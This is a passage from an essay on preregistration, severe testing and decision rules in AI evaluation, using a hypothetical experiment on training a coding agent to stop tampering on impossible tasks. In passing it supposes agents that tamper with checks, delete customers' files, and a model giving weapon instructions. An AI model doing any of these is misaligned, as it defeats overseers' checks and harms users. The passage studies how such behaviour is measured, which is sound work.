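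This only partly answers Szollosi and colleagues, and Lakens accepts that registration doesn't in itself make a study better. Registration won't strengthen a weak theory, but it can reveal the weakness, because a theory that permits nearly any result will produce a plan in which nearly any result counts as success.

A test can be severe without a plan. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, recalls finding a dent in her 1976 Camaro and looking for a car whose tail fin matched it. She formed her hypothesis from the same dent she used to test it, but this didn't matter because a perfect match was so unlikely to be a coincidence. Similarly, if an agent searches 10,000 conversations and finds one in which a model gave a user working instructions for a weapon, nobody needs a registered hypothesis to believe that it happened. A claim about how often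 it happens is different, because the agent could have chosen which conversations to count.

Rubin argues that the severity defence fails in ordinary practice, where researchers may change their plan when the data look odd. In Mayo's account, severity depends on how often a procedure would go wrong over many repetitions. Nobody knows how often the researchers would have changed their plan with other data, so nobody knows the error rate. Rubin concludes that a registered plan which allows such changes is no more transparent about severity than no plan.

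That goes too far if the plan limits which changes researchers may make, or if they report the results with and without each change. His point about the unknown error rate is sound, but a developer can estimate the rate for a research agent, which, unlike a human researcher, can repeat a study hundreds of times. The developer could give the agent 400 simulated data sets with no real effect, let it change the plan as its instructions allow, and count the false positives. If the true rate were 5%, the estimate would usually be within about 2 percentage points. However, the agent might behave differently with real data.

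### When someone wants a particular decision

A decision rule makes an experiment worth running, but it also gives people a reason to influence the result. Suppose the tampering experiment uses two equally common kinds of impossible task. The new training cuts tampering from 20% to 10% on tasks with contradictory instructions and has no effect on tasks with a missing file, so the overall rate falls from 20% to 15%. With 1,000 mixed tasks for each version, the team has about a 50% chance of adopting the training.

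An engineer who wants the team to adopt it could register only the tasks with contradictory instructions, which would raise that chance to over 99%. A colleague who would rather abandon it could register only the tasks with missing files and have an 80% chance of succeeding. Each would be choosing the cases that favor the result they want, as the drug company does when it picks its patients. Both plans would name the exact tasks, and a research agent could carry out either without deviating from it.

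The simplest protection is to have a script draw the tasks at random from those customers' agents have encountered. If that isn't possible, the engineer and the sceptical colleague should agree on the tasks before either sees a result.

The engineer could also influence the decision by persuading the team to register a lower threshold. Suppose the training cuts tampering by 3 points. The team has about a 12% chance of adopting it with the registered threshold of 5 points, but about a 41% chance with a threshold of 3 points. The lower threshold might be right if the training costs very little, so the plan should give the costs and benefits used to set the threshold.

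The team could hide the threshold from the research agent along with the forecasts, so that the agent wouldn't know which result leads to which decision. But then the agent couldn't warn the team if the study was too small to show which side of the threshold the result falls on, and somebody else would have to check.

Finally, the team can ignore its own rule. Sometimes it should, for example if the new training reduces tampering but turns out to make the coding agent delete customers' files. Whoever overrides a rule should record the reason and the date, so that others can look for a pattern. If a company has overridden eight rules and released the product sooner every time, it is hard to believe that each case was special. If overrides were equally likely to speed up or delay a release, all eight would speed it up only once in 256 times.
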